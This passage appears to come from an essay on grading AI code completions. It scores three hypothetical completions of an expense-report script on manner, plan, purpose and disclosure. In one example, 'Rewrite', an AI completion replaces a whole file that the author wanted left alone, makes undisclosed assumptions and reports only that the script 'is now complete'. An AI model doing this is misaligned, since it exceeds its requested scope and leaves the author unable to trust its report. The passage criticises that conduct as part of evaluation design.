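- **Monthly totals:** It adds a function that compares each month's total with the limit and changes nothing else. Its note states both of its assumptions and reports that 14 rows with no amount are missing from the totals.
- **Single items:** It adds a function in the same style that checks each expense separately. Its note says that it took "large" to mean single expenses, but doesn't mention the treatment of an expense exactly at the limit or the missing rows.
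- **Rewrite:** It replaces the whole file. The new script checks monthly totals with a separate limit for each kind of expense, keeps rows with no amount, accepts several date formats and draws a chart. Its note says only that the script is now complete.

The author and the checker might score them like this:

| | Monthly totals | Single items | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Plan | 4 | 1 | 2 |
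| Purpose | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Working functions left unchanged | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Assumptions disclosed | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 5 |

The first version loses a point for purpose because it shows the manager that March was over the limit but not who bought what. The rewrite serves that purpose best, but it drops the single limit and changes a function the author wanted left alone.

Adding up the first three rows gives totals of 11, 6 and 7, so the rewrite would beat the single-item version. That seems wrong, because the author can read the single-item version's note, see the misunderstanding and have it corrected in a minute, while the rewrite may already have broken the other program. It is better to report the scores separately and to fail any completion that changes something the author had listed as not to be changed, much as FrontierCode does with its blocking criteria.

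The older measures would rank these versions differently. Style software would probably score the single-item version as highly as the monthly one. The rewrite would pass a test that used the March case, and it might win if the tester asked only which report the author would rather receive. If the author was too busy to open the file and so made no edits, all three versions would have a perfect edit distance of zero.

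The meaning of the single-item version's low score for plan depends on the other readers' answers. If only six of the ten said that March should be flagged, the fragment was ambiguous and the finisher made a reasonable mistake. If all ten said so, the finisher read the script badly.

The result also depends on what this author happened to write down. If the record had said "I don't care what happens to this code, I just need something the manager can use", the rewrite would have deserved a 4 for plan, and changing all three functions wouldn't have counted against it. It should still have disclosed its assumptions, since the manager may want to know why the rent has a separate limit.
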